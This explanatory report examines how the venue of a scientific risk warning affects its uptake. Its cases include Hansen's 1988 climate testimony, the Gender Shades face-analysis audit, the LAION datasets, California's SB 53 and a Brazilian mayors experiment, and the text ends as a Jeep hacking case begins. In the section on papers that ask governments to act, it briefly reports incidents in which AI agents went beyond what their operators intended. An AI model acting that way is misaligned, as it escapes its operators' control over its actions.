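# How the Venue of a Scientific Risk Warning Affects Its Uptake by Industry and Government

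## What counts as a warning, a venue and uptake

Scientists who believe that something will cause harm can warn others by publishing a paper, speaking at an industry conference, testifying before a legislature or signing an open letter. Someone with limited time to report a danger needs to know which of these changes what companies do or what governments require. Climate change is a well-documented older case, and artificial intelligence (AI) has provided many newer ones since 2015. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable AI models. Most of their safety practices are voluntary, so a warning can change them without a new law, and the companies can later reverse the change.

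### Warnings and venues

A risk warning is a statement by someone with relevant expertise that a named harm may follow unless somebody acts. A forecast, such as a 70% chance of rain, is a prediction without a call to prevent the outcome. A complaint is about a wrong that the speaker thinks has already happened, and the speaker usually wants redress. Lobbying is pressing for a particular decision on behalf of an organisation or cause.

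One statement can be several of these at once. On 23 June 1988 the US Senate's energy committee heard the climate scientist James Hansen, who directed a NASA research institute. It also heard from Michael Oppenheimer. In *Testimony of Dr. Michael Oppenheimer* (1988) he introduced himself as an atmospheric physicist and as a senior scientist with the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group. Oppenheimer's employer does not turn a scientific claim into lobbying, though a senator might reasonably hear the claim and the group's preferred remedy with different degrees of trust. (Whether a speaker's credibility outweighs the setting is a separate question.)

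A venue is the setting in which someone gives a warning. Venues differ in who is present, who chooses the speakers, whether anyone must answer, and what record remains.

| Venue | Who is present | Who chooses the speakers | Must anyone answer? | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Readers, mostly other researchers | Editors and reviewers, or the authors alone if they post it themselves | No | The full text, usually with methods and data |
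| Industry conference | Company staff, customers, invited experts | The organisers, sometimes with sponsors | No, though other speakers may reply | A programme, sometimes slides or a recording |
| Legislative hearing | Legislators, aides, other witnesses, reporters | The committee, through its chair and staff | Witnesses answer legislators; legislators owe witnesses no reply | Written statements and an official transcript |
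| Open letter | Nobody in a room; anyone may read it | Whoever drafts it and whoever agrees to sign | No | The text and the list of signatories |

Of the four venues, only the hearing carries a duty to answer, and that duty falls on the person giving the warning. The audience is also less captive than it looks on television. *Accommodating Climate Change Science* (Besel, 2013) reports that six to twelve witnesses a day spoke at the Senate hearings where Hansen testified, each summarising a written statement that the senators already had, while senators came and went as their schedules dictated. A private briefing can bring together the same legislators and the same expert, but the public gets no record of what anyone said.

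The choice of speakers matters most when judging influence. A committee chair who already wants a climate bill will invite scientists who are worried about the climate. If the bill then appears, the hearing looks influential even if the chair would have introduced the bill without it. This false appearance of influence is a selection effect, which arises because a venue admits only warnings its hosts already wanted to hear. Papers and open letters are less prone to it because their authors don't need a host who is in a position to act, but they also have no guarantee that anyone in such a position will read them.

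### Uptake, and the four conditions

Uptake is what the recipients of a warning do with it, and it has five levels. The first is attention from the press, the public or officials. The second is a place on the official agenda, which a warning gets when a body with power takes it up, for instance in a bill or a board meeting. The third is a stated commitment to act. The fourth is changed practice at a company or agency. The fifth is a binding rule, meaning a law, treaty or similar obligation that the recipient cannot simply drop.

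The levels need not occur in order. A company can change its practice without announcing anything, and a politician can make a promise before any committee has met. A high score at one level does not predict a high score at the next. NASW's *Setting The Agenda On Global Warming* reports that researchers have had trouble finding evidence that more news stories about a problem make the public rank it higher, and have even asked whose agenda the media set. Uptake can also be reversed at any level, so each grade should include the date it applies to. In the case below, a commitment made in August no longer stood by the following May.

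A warning changes something only if four conditions hold:

1. It reaches people who can act.
2. They believe it.
3. They have a reason to act now. (Political scientists speak of policy windows, the periods when action is unusually easy.)
4. They would not have acted anyway.

Evidence about particular warnings can support or undermine these premises. If a warning never reaches the right people, or they disbelieve it, or they see no hurry, then probably nothing happens, which is fairly easy to observe. The premise that they would not have acted anyway is harder to check, because when it is false they still act, and their action is credited to the warning.

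### Attribution

Attribution means deciding how much of a later change the warning caused. There are three usual ways to do this.

The simplest way to identify uptake is to look for a decision-maker who cites the warning. In June 2008 a committee of the US House of Representatives hosted Hansen for the twentieth anniversary of his 1988 testimony, and the Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming's *Global Warming Twenty Years Later* (2008) said the testimony "sounded the alarm bell". This is evidence of the testimony's reputation but poor evidence of its effect, because politicians also cite scientists out of courtesy or to support a position they already hold, and people who were persuaded often leave no record of it.

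The second method is to look at timing and count a change as uptake if it came soon after the warning. But other events in the same weeks may have caused the change. Institutions also announce decisions long after they begin making them, so a change that seems to follow a warning may have begun before it.

The third method compares the warned body with a similar one that nobody warned. If only the warned body changed, the evidence for influence is much stronger. But close matches are rare, and news of a public warning reaches the supposedly unwarned body too. Worse, the warned body may have received the warning because it was already interested, which brings back the selection effect.

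### Hansen's testimony of June 1988

Hansen (1988) told the Senate in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* that the earth was warmer than at any time in about a century of measurements, that the greenhouse effect was very probably the cause, and that it was already large enough to make summer heat waves more likely. These conclusions are more modest than the testimony's reputation as the warning that worked. Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress*, written twenty years later, credits it with making global warming a political issue "almost overnight".

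Hansen's famous "99 percent confidence" was that the warming was a real trend and not a chance fluctuation. He claimed only "a high degree of confidence" that the greenhouse effect was the cause, and said that nobody could blame a specific drought on it. His only explicit request was for better climate models and more observations. Read strictly, the oral statement is close to a forecast. It counts as a warning because the scenarios behind it ran from business as usual to drastic emission cuts, which implied that the outcome depended on what people did.

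The testimony quickly drew a great deal of attention. *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026), a history published by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), records that American newspapers ran ten times as many articles on global warming in 1988 as in 1987. In September 1988, 58% of Americans recalled having heard or read about the greenhouse effect, up from 38% in 1981. That comparison overstates the testimony's effect, though. By AIP's account, roughly half the public already knew of the problem when the summer began, so most of the twenty-point rise probably came earlier.

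The weather may explain the rest. Heat and drought were in the news before Hansen spoke on 23 June, and reporters were already speculating about causes. A large climate conference in Toronto, forest fires in Yellowstone National Park and Hurricane Gilbert followed. Some of the coverage also changed Hansen's message. The Associated Press (2018), republishing a version of its 1988 story, correctly reported that the drought at the time could not be blamed on warming, but according to AIP, other outlets reported that Hansen was virtually certain it could.

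Hansen had testified to the same committee on the same subject in November 1987, also with Senator Timothy Wirth of Colorado in the chair, and reporters paid little attention. The venue was the same both times, so it cannot explain why the later hearing drew more coverage. Besel thinks Hansen had learned to speak to non-scientists. AIP gives more weight to the heat, and adds that Hansen had told Wirth's staff that the November hearing might have worked better in hot weather, after which they scheduled the next one for summer. Because the wording and the weather both changed, comparing the two hearings cannot show how much each contributed.

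**Official agenda.** On 28 July 1988, five weeks after the testimony, sixteen senators presented a package of legislation. One goal of the main bill, *S. 2667* (U.S. Senate, 1988), was to cut carbon dioxide emissions by at least 20% by 2000. The energy committee held hearings on it on 11 August and 19 and 20 September (U.S. Senate, 1988). AIP counts about 32 climate bills in Congress in that period.

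This is uptake, but the package's principal author was Wirth, who had arranged for Hansen to testify and had been holding hearings on the subject since the previous year, so the testimony can hardly have converted him. The other fifteen sponsors are better, though uncertain, evidence of its influence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *16 Senators Unveil Broad Plan to Combat ‘Greenhouse Effect’*, the two chief sponsors expected nothing beyond committee hearings before that Congress ended.

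**Stated commitment.** In August 1988 George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised in Michigan to counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect" and to convene an international conference on the environment. Hansen (2024), in *Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger*, recounts that Bush's chief of staff, John Sununu, ordered American delegates to a climate meeting in Geneva in late May 1989 to make no commitment. The White House budget office had already rewritten parts of Hansen's testimony for a hearing on 8 May. One insertion in effect called the projected changes in drought and storms unreliable, and another revision limited climate policy to measures that made sense for other reasons. Hansen was a party to the dispute and tells it from his side, but the reversal took less than a year.

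There is little evidence that the testimony changed practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change* (2006) lists measures such as monitoring carbon dioxide from power utilities, improving the efficiency of appliances and offering incentives for renewable energy. It describes them as proposed or undertaken over the previous decade. That was years after the testimony, with many other influences in between, so the grade for changed practice is "not shown".

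**Binding rule.** The United States ratified the United Nations climate convention in 1992 without committing to firm targets or dates (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The convention called on industrialised countries to take the lead in reducing greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol would have added legally binding reductions, but President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The 20% cut that senators had proposed for 2000 never became a national obligation.

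The remaining achievement, and the one people most readily associate with the summer of 1988, is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which governments commission assessments of climate science. It held its first session on 9–11 November 1988, less than five months after Hansen testified. Judged by timing alone, his testimony looks like a cause of the panel's creation.

*Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) traces the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to a scientific workshop at Villach, Austria, in 1985. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme, wanted a climate treaty and wrote to the US secretary of state to urge action. American agencies discussed the letter in 1986 and disagreed. The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach findings. The Environmental Protection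 Agency and the State Department were open to a treaty but wanted governments involved in the science first. The agencies compromised by proposing an intergovernmental assessment, which also let a reluctant administration postpone expensive action.

The governing council of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, asked for such a body in June 1987. On 25 March 1988 the WMO's secretary-general wrote to ask governments whether they wanted to be represented on it. The council met from 7 to 16 June 1988 (IPCC, 1989) and agreed to establish the panel. In its resolution, *Res. 4 (EC-XL)* (WMO, 1988), the council referred to earlier UN and WMO decisions and to recent scientific meetings. The session closed a week before Hansen testified.

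Accounts differ slightly on when the panel was founded. The panel's own secretariat, in IPCC (2007), uses the June 1988 session, while Skodvin (2022), in *Origin and Design*, uses the 1987 decision and stresses American interests in keeping control of the process. Either date comes before Hansen's testimony, so the panel would have existed without the hearing. Agrawala concludes that the hot summer of 1988 had no role in the decision to create the panel, though it may have increased later interest in it. The UN General Assembly endorsed the panel in that later period, on 6 December 1988, and Hansen may have contributed to the warm reception.

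## Academic papers and research conferences

The case for publishing a warning as an academic paper has three premises:

1. Other researchers check the claim, which gives the people who can act a reason to believe it.
2. The claim is about a fault that outsiders can measure, so a company can't easily deny it, or say it has fixed it when it hasn't.
3. The company can fix the fault at a price it is willing to pay.

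If all of these are true, a company that learns of the fault will probably fix it. But the company may not see the paper, and the argument includes no reason to act this year rather than next. Research conferences, where researchers present peer-reviewed papers, widen the audience a little, but mostly to other researchers.

### The Gender Shades audit

The best-documented success for this venue is an audit of face-analysis software. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. This task, called gender classification, differs from face recognition, which matches a face to a particular person.

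Researchers' usual test sets were a poor guide to how well such products worked for everyone. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of a US government benchmark and 86.2% of another common one. So Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, choosing countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through each product and counted the wrong labels.

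The products' overall error rates were 6.3% for Microsoft, 10.0% for Face++ and 12.1% for IBM. For darker-skinned women the rates were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%, while no product got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong. Differences in photo quality don't seem to explain the gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, but the South African portraits were about as good as the European ones and covered a wide range of skin types. On the South African portraits alone, every error Microsoft's product made was on a darker-skinned woman.

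Buolamwini and Gebru warned that a confident misidentification by face software, which police departments were already using, could lead to a false accusation. Their study tested gender classification rather than identification, which matters for what the companies later fixed.

On 19 December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent *Gender Shades* to the three companies it audited, with the company names removed. The New York Times covered the results, with the names, on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the paper at a research conference on fairness and accountability on 24 February. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) compares this to the way security researchers disclose software flaws, by telling the maker privately, allowing some time for a repair, and then publishing. This case therefore can't show what effect the paper would have had without the private notice and newspaper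 coverage.

### The re-audit

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on 21 August 2018. They added Amazon, because it was promoting face recognition to police, and Kairos, a small company whose founder had responded publicly to the original study.

| Company | Named in the 2018 paper? | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, August 2018 |
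|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | No data | 22.5% | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | No data | 31.4% | 31.4 points |

All three named companies released new versions, and the improvement was largest for darker-skinned women, the group for whom the products had worked worst. IBM took 66 days, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190, apparently counting from the private notice. If so, IBM's new version came out the day before the conference talk, which suggests that the notice and the approaching publicity prompted much of the response.

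This comparison between warned and unwarned companies is unusually good evidence, but Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that nobody had tested Amazon's and Kairos's products in 2017, so nobody knows how much those products improved over the same period. They might have started out even worse than IBM's and improved just as fast. Amazon was also not really unwarned, because it could read about the warning in the press like everyone else in the industry.

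IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced new versions of their systems. The researchers had not shared the portraits with any company, so the companies could not train on them, although the paper described the method well enough for them to build a similar set. General progress in the field could explain some of the improvement, and the error rate for lighter-skinned men was already too low to fall much. But it would be a strange coincidence for three companies to cut this particular error so sharply within seven months of the paper's appearance. The fourth condition, that the companies would not have acted anyway, probably holds for the timing and size of the improvement.

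When IBM repeated the audit itself, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. Without a published method, outsiders would have had to take IBM's figure on trust. Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors at once also helped, because each company could see that its rivals might fix the fault first.

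The repair addressed only part of the warning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Better gender labels do not help someone whom police have wrongly matched to a suspect. IBM's attempt to collect more varied training data also caused a new problem, because the company took photographs from Flickr without asking the people in them.

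### What the 2020 police moratoriums owed to the audit

In June 2020 IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its product, Rekognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until the United States had a federal law. The timing suggests that the companies were responding to the police murder of George Floyd in Minneapolis a few weeks earlier, rather than to Gender Shades, which people sometimes credit but which was more than two years old. Kade Crockford, who directs a technology programme at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts, ties the decisions to the protests that followed the murder, when well-known brands were promising to act against racism.

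The research does seem to have influenced what the companies gave up. ACLU campaigners and shareholders had cited the audit in letters to Amazon, then-Senator Kamala Harris had cited it in letters to federal agencies, and Buolamwini had testified to Congress about it in 2019. By the time the protests prompted the companies to act in June 2020, critics had spent two years explaining what was wrong with face recognition. The companies might have made a different gesture if the research hadn't existed, but there is little sign that Amazon would have made one without the protests. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Continues Moratorium on Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software* (2021), Amazon still disputed the findings about Rekognition.

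Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in May 2021, without explanation. Computer Weekly reports that a Justice Department inventory, which journalists found in January 2024, listed the FBI as a user of Rekognition. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville were among the first cities to restrict or ban government use of the technology. Members of Congress have been proposing a federal moratorium since 2020. In September 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) described a new version that would require federal agencies to get explicit permission from Congress. The audit can therefore be credited with a changed practice in 2018, and partly credited with a stated commitment in 2020 and some local rules.

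### Two datasets of images

Two cases involving training data help separate peer review from the other premises. In June 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane posted a paper, *Large Image Datasets*, about the collections of pictures that researchers use to train vision systems. One was 80 Million Tiny Images, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and New York University had built in the 2000s by running a long list of nouns through image search engines. Prabhu and Birhane found that it labeled some photographs of people with racial slurs and sexist insults. The Register, a technology news site, alerted MIT, and the dataset's creators permanently withdrew it that month. They said the pictures, at 32 by 32 pixels, were too small to screen by eye.

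The creators acted within days, before a conference had accepted the paper. They did not need reviewers to tell them that the slurs were there, because anyone could search the labels. Withdrawal was also cheap, since the dataset was old and nobody's revenue depended on it. (It was also the month of the protests, which may have made a slow response look worse.)

LAION, a German non-profit, publishes huge lists of links to pictures on the web, with their captions. In October 2021 Birhane, Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe examined LAION-400M, which has about 400 million entries, and found pornography, depictions of rape and racist captions. In March 2022 LAION released a much bigger list, LAION-5B, with tags that estimated whether a picture was unsafe, and left the filtering to users. Developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B.

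LAION took both lists offline in December 2023, after David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 3,226 entries linking to suspected images of child sexual abuse. Thiel had compared entries with databases of known abuse images, and child-protection organisations confirmed many of the matches. In August 2024 LAION published a cleaned version.

Both warnings to LAION came from researchers who had examined the data, and both could be checked. The content reported in 2021 was offensive but mostly legal, and the people who could withdraw the dataset thought a warning label was enough. In 2023, anyone who downloaded the linked pictures risked committing a crime, so LAION had a reason to act at once. Being a paper does not explain why the 2021 warning failed, since Thiel's report had no more formal standing and had not been through a journal.

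These cases suggest that the premise about peer review is the weakest of the three. Peer review matters more when readers can't check a claim themselves, as is often the case, but it adds little when a company or a dataset's owner can confirm a fault in an afternoon.

### How far companies draw on this research

Gender Shades might be an exception. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das et al., 2024) analyzed more than 6 million peer-reviewed articles and 32 million patent citations. It found that most AI firms did little or no research on the ethical, social and legal aspects of AI, including firms that publish heavily on conventional AI. Corporate patents also rarely cited this research, so Ahmed and colleagues infer that companies seldom build on it when they develop products.

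Ahmed and colleagues' finding about patents is good evidence that companies don't commercialise this research, but weaker evidence that they ignore its warnings. Companies cite earlier work in patents mainly to show what is new about an invention, and they don't usually patent a repair. Microsoft's improvement in 2018, for example, would not appear in patent data.

A newer study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025), gives a more mixed picture. It compared safety and reliability research from five leading AI companies and six universities, using 1,178 papers written between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies were doing such research, but they increasingly concentrated on testing and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. On that evidence, a warning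 about a model's behaviour in testing is more likely to interest someone inside a company than a warning about bias in a released product, like Gender Shades.

### How Congress cites science

Legislators are harder to reach by publishing. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, by Furnas, LaPira and Wang (*Science*, April 2025), examined how they use scientific papers. The study began with 641,894 US policy documents from 1995 to 2021 and focused on 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. It matched 424,199 references in these documents to a database of 122 million scientific publications.

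The share of the documents that cited science rose from less than 20% in 1995 to more than 35% in 2020. But documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control, and left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite it as right-leaning ones. To check that this was not just a difference between committees, Furnas and colleagues followed committees that changed hands. A switch from Republican to Democratic control brought an average of 196 more citations per committee in the next two-year Congress.

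The two parties also cite mostly different papers, and only 5 to 6% of the cited papers appeared in documents from both sides. Some of the low overlap is unavoidable, because a paper cited only once can't be cited by both parties. To account for this, Furnas and colleagues shuffled the citations at random, keeping the totals for each party and each paper the same, and got an expected overlap of 12 to 13%. Among papers with at least two citations, 31.1% of those cited in Congress were cited by both parties, against an expected 58.7%. Only papers with 14 or more citations from committees reached the expected level. Two think-tank documents about the minimum wage, one from each side, cited 62 papers between them and had one in common.

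Trust may explain part of the gap. In a survey of about 3,500 people who work in and around government, 96.0% of Democrats and 63.7% of Republicans said they at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. The share who trusted them completely was 44.1% among Democrats and 9.9% among Republicans. Republicans may therefore be less likely than Democrats to believe the same paper, even if nothing in it is partisan.

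Some of the difference may be another selection effect, reflecting which experts a committee invited rather than what its members read. The committee documents include hearing transcripts and written statements, and the party in control chooses most of the witnesses. The gap was in fact largest in the House and in the documents from committee meetings. Furnas and colleagues also point out that scientists lean Democratic and may study questions that Democrats care about. And a citation, like the tributes to Hansen, is weak evidence of influence.

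The study does not cover the states. Matthew Motta, a health-policy researcher at Boston University, told The Journalist's Resource for its article *Study reveals stark divide in how Democrats and Republicans cite science* that much of the political activity for and against science takes place in state legislatures, for which nobody has comparable data. California's legislature passed the AI law discussed below.

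### Papers that ask governments to act

Some papers are written for governments from the start. In "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress," published in Science on 20 May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued that companies were racing to build systems that could act on their own, that safety research was lagging, and that governments lacked institutions able to prevent misuse or recklessness. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. They asked governments for regulators with technical expertise and for safety requirements that tighten automatically as AI systems become more capable.

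The paper was deliberately published just before an AI summit in Seoul. The University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), presented it as a message to the leaders who were about to meet there. In it, one of the researchers complained that there were "more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies". Sixteen companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the summit the next day. As with the founding of the IPCC, the dates make it unlikely that publication led to the commitments, because companies don't negotiate such a text overnight. An earlier draft had been in circulation since October 2023 and may have influenced the negotiations, but there is no good evidence of how much. The commitments also fell well short of what the paper requested, and no major government or company is known to have adopted its one-third target.

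The second example is more recent and has had less time to influence industry and government. On 28 September 2026, a programme at the University of Cambridge published a paper about AI systems that automate AI research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises it. An intelligence explosion here is a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, compressing years of progress into months or less. As preliminary evidence, the researchers cite Anthropic's estimate that AI did 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

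They made three requests of policymakers:

- Find out how far companies have automated their research, for instance by placing auditors inside them and requiring them to report key figures.
- Prepare ways to slow or stop the process, such as safety requirements for continued development, a speed limit on growth in capabilities, and international agreements that governments can verify.
- Prepare society for the effects, including emergency plans for cyberattacks, disease outbreaks and loss of control over AI systems.

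The paper had more than 20 authors. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they included Hinton and Bengio, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. The warning therefore reached people who can act on it, because some of them wrote it, but their employers had not committed to anything.

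Unlike Gender Shades, the Cambridge paper has few of the features that support the argument for this venue. It is a white paper from a university programme, so its credibility rests mainly on its authors' reputations. It warns of a future event that nobody can yet measure and that no single company can prevent with a new release. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, notes that the researchers themselves think the explosion is far from certain, since shortages of computing power, slow training runs or diminishing returns could prevent it. An official who wants to wait can quote that passage. The researchers answer that once the process starts there may be no time left to respond, so waiting for proof is also risky. This is a reasonable reply if the chance of an explosion is more than tiny, but it is much harder to act on than an error rate.

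The closest thing to an official reply came from the British government two months later. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said that AI was approaching a dangerous point at which systems could build themselves without human control. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. The agreement's principles would include prompt incident reporting and independent checks on developers, which resemble requests in the Cambridge paper.

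The announcement does not mention the paper. It credits conversations with the AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body, and with the heads of AI companies. Burnham had spoken to the chief executive of Anthropic and the chair of Google DeepMind two days earlier. The government was also paying attention before the paper appeared. On 7 September the AI minister told Parliament about a series of incidents over the summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The paper may have made it easier for officials to talk openly about self-improving AI. The public evidence supports the conclusion that the issue reached the official agenda and that the government stated a commitment. The paper is one possible influence on this, but a lesser one than the institute, the companies and the incidents.

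### Reports that governments commission

A government that commissions a report has more reason to act on it than one that receives a paper, because it chose the experts, expects the document, and will look foolish if it ignores advice it requested. For the same reason, the selection effect is strong, so commissioned reports are the hardest case to judge. California has the clearest example.

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The same day, he asked experts to help develop an approach based on better evidence. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.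 They published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. They recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of serious incidents, that outside experts be able to test models, and that the law protect whistleblowers.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the vetoed bill, already had a smaller bill under way, SB 53, which covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025, a few weeks after the final report, he added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing the earlier bill, and it took effect in January 2026.

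| The group's recommendation | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Developers disclose their safety practices | Large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish a report with each new frontier model |
| The state collects reports of serious incidents | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days |
| Outside experts test models | Large developers say how far they used outside evaluators; the law does not make them use any |
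| Legal protection for whistleblowers | Included, and already in the bill before the final report |

The law closely matches the group's report, which came first, and the legislature credits the group in the law's opening findings. This is an unusually clear case of an expert report leading to AI law, and the uptake took the strongest form, a binding rule with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

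The fourth condition is the problem, because Wiener wanted to regulate these companies before the group existed and had already passed a stronger bill, so the report can't have persuaded him of the danger. Governor Newsom was the one who needed persuading. Most plausibly, the report showed what Newsom would sign, and Wiener wrote a bill to fit. A purely scientific paper making the same points would probably not have done this, because Newsom would have had no stake in it. Not everything the report recommended became law. A July version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Companies also had some say, and Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before it became law.

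The International AI Safety Report has had a wider audience and less direct effect. Governments agreed to commission it at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and Bengio chairs it. In the interim edition, the UK's science department, DSIT (2024), stated that the report does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. The experts summarise research on what AI can do and what could go wrong, and by design they do not recommend policies. That makes it easier for about thirty countries to support the report, but it gives ministers who agree with it no specific action to take.

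The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, contributed indirectly to SB 53, a California law. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models cited the report and adopted its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. The group's recommendations then shaped SB 53, but the law's disclosure and reporting duties came from the California group, not the international panel.

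There is no comparable line for the second edition, published in February 2026. Bengio also led one of the groups that drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the code came out in July 2025, before that edition. The British announcement of November 2026 did not mention the report either, even though Britain had hosted the summit that commissioned it.

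## Industry conferences and expert gatherings

A scientist who speaks at an industry conference is in the same building as people who could act on the warning, whereas an academic paper may not reach them. But the organisers choose the speakers, and passing on bad news is rarely their main purpose. There are also several kinds of conference, which work quite differently.

Ai4 is an AI trade show held in Las Vegas every August. For its 2026 event, it advertised more than 12,000 attendees, 1,000 speakers and 400 exhibitors. The consultancy EY was a platinum sponsor and also ran its own sessions. Most people there buy or sell products built on AI models, and few train the models.

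At security conferences such as Black Hat and DEF CON, researchers describe faults they have found in particular products. The product's maker doesn't choose the speakers and often doesn't want the talk to happen, but it usually knows the date in advance.

An invitation-only retreat gathers a few dozen to a few hundred experts. The selection effect is strongest here because the hosts choose the audience as well as the speakers, and most people who accept an invitation to spend a weekend discussing a danger already take it seriously.

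### The Brazilian mayors experiment

Most evidence about conferences shows only that someone gave a talk and something happened later. The best exception is an experiment in Brazil, though it did not concern AI or danger. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with the national association of municipalities, which holds a convention every four years for mayors about to start a term.

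The researchers studied 1,818 mayors of small and medium-sized towns who were attending the convention in late 2016. They invited 881, chosen at random, by email and text message to an optional session on raising local tax revenue. The other 937 received no invitation but could attend everything else. In the 45-minute session, a local instructor explained how researchers measure whether a policy works, showed a template for a letter reminding people to pay their taxes, and reported how much such letters had increased payment in earlier trials. Attendees left with a printed summary.

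Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls 15 to 24 months later and reached someone in 81% of the towns. Among towns whose mayors were not invited, 31.7% were using reminders. Attending the session raised the share of towns using reminders by 10.3 percentage points.

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. They were younger and more often had degrees, so their towns might have adopted the letters anyway. Hjort and colleagues therefore compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, and scaled up the difference to allow for the invited mayors who stayed away. The resulting 10.3 points is the effect of attending for mayors who come when invited. The invitation alone raised adoption by only about four points. The 10.3-point estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero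 to about 20 points.

Two findings suggest that the research itself made the difference. At the follow-up, officials in the invited group had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters worked, including tax officials who had not attended the session. The session also had no effect on towns' use of online purchasing, a policy it did not cover, which makes it less likely that the invited towns were just exaggerating how modern they were. The researchers emailed a link to the summary to invited mayors who had skipped the session, but few clicked on it, which is weak evidence in favour of presenting research in person.

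In a companion experiment, 764 municipal officials guessed how much a preschool programme would help children, and many then saw the result of a study. Those who saw it moved their guesses roughly a third of the way towards the result on average, and about a quarter did not change theirs. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials discounted results they disliked. That is more encouraging than the partisan gap in how Congress cites science, though American parties may disagree more about the subjects they legislate on.

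The uninvited mayors were at the same convention, so the experiment does not compare a convention with other venues. A trial with congressional offices, in which the expert goes to the legislator, tests a different setting. The policy was unusually easy to adopt, because reminder letters bring a mayor money, cost little and offend few people, and a third of the towns already sent them. Hjort and colleagues caution that expensive or politically sensitive policies might spread less readily, and that a less trusted host might have had less success.

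A scientist who warns an AI company usually asks it to delay a product or spend more on safety. Much of the benefit goes to people outside the company, and a competitor may take the lost sales. Ten points is therefore probably too high a guess for a talk that asks for restraint. The guess could be too low when the danger threatens the listener's own business and is about to become public, as is usual at a security conference.

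### The Jeep recall of 2015

In 2013 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek described at a conference how they had interfered with the controls of a Toyota and a Ford using a laptop plugged into the car. Many carmakers were unmoved because an attacker would have needed to be inside the vehicle. According to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, the researchers then set out to show that someone could do it remotely, and chose Fiat Chrysler's Jeep Cherokee.

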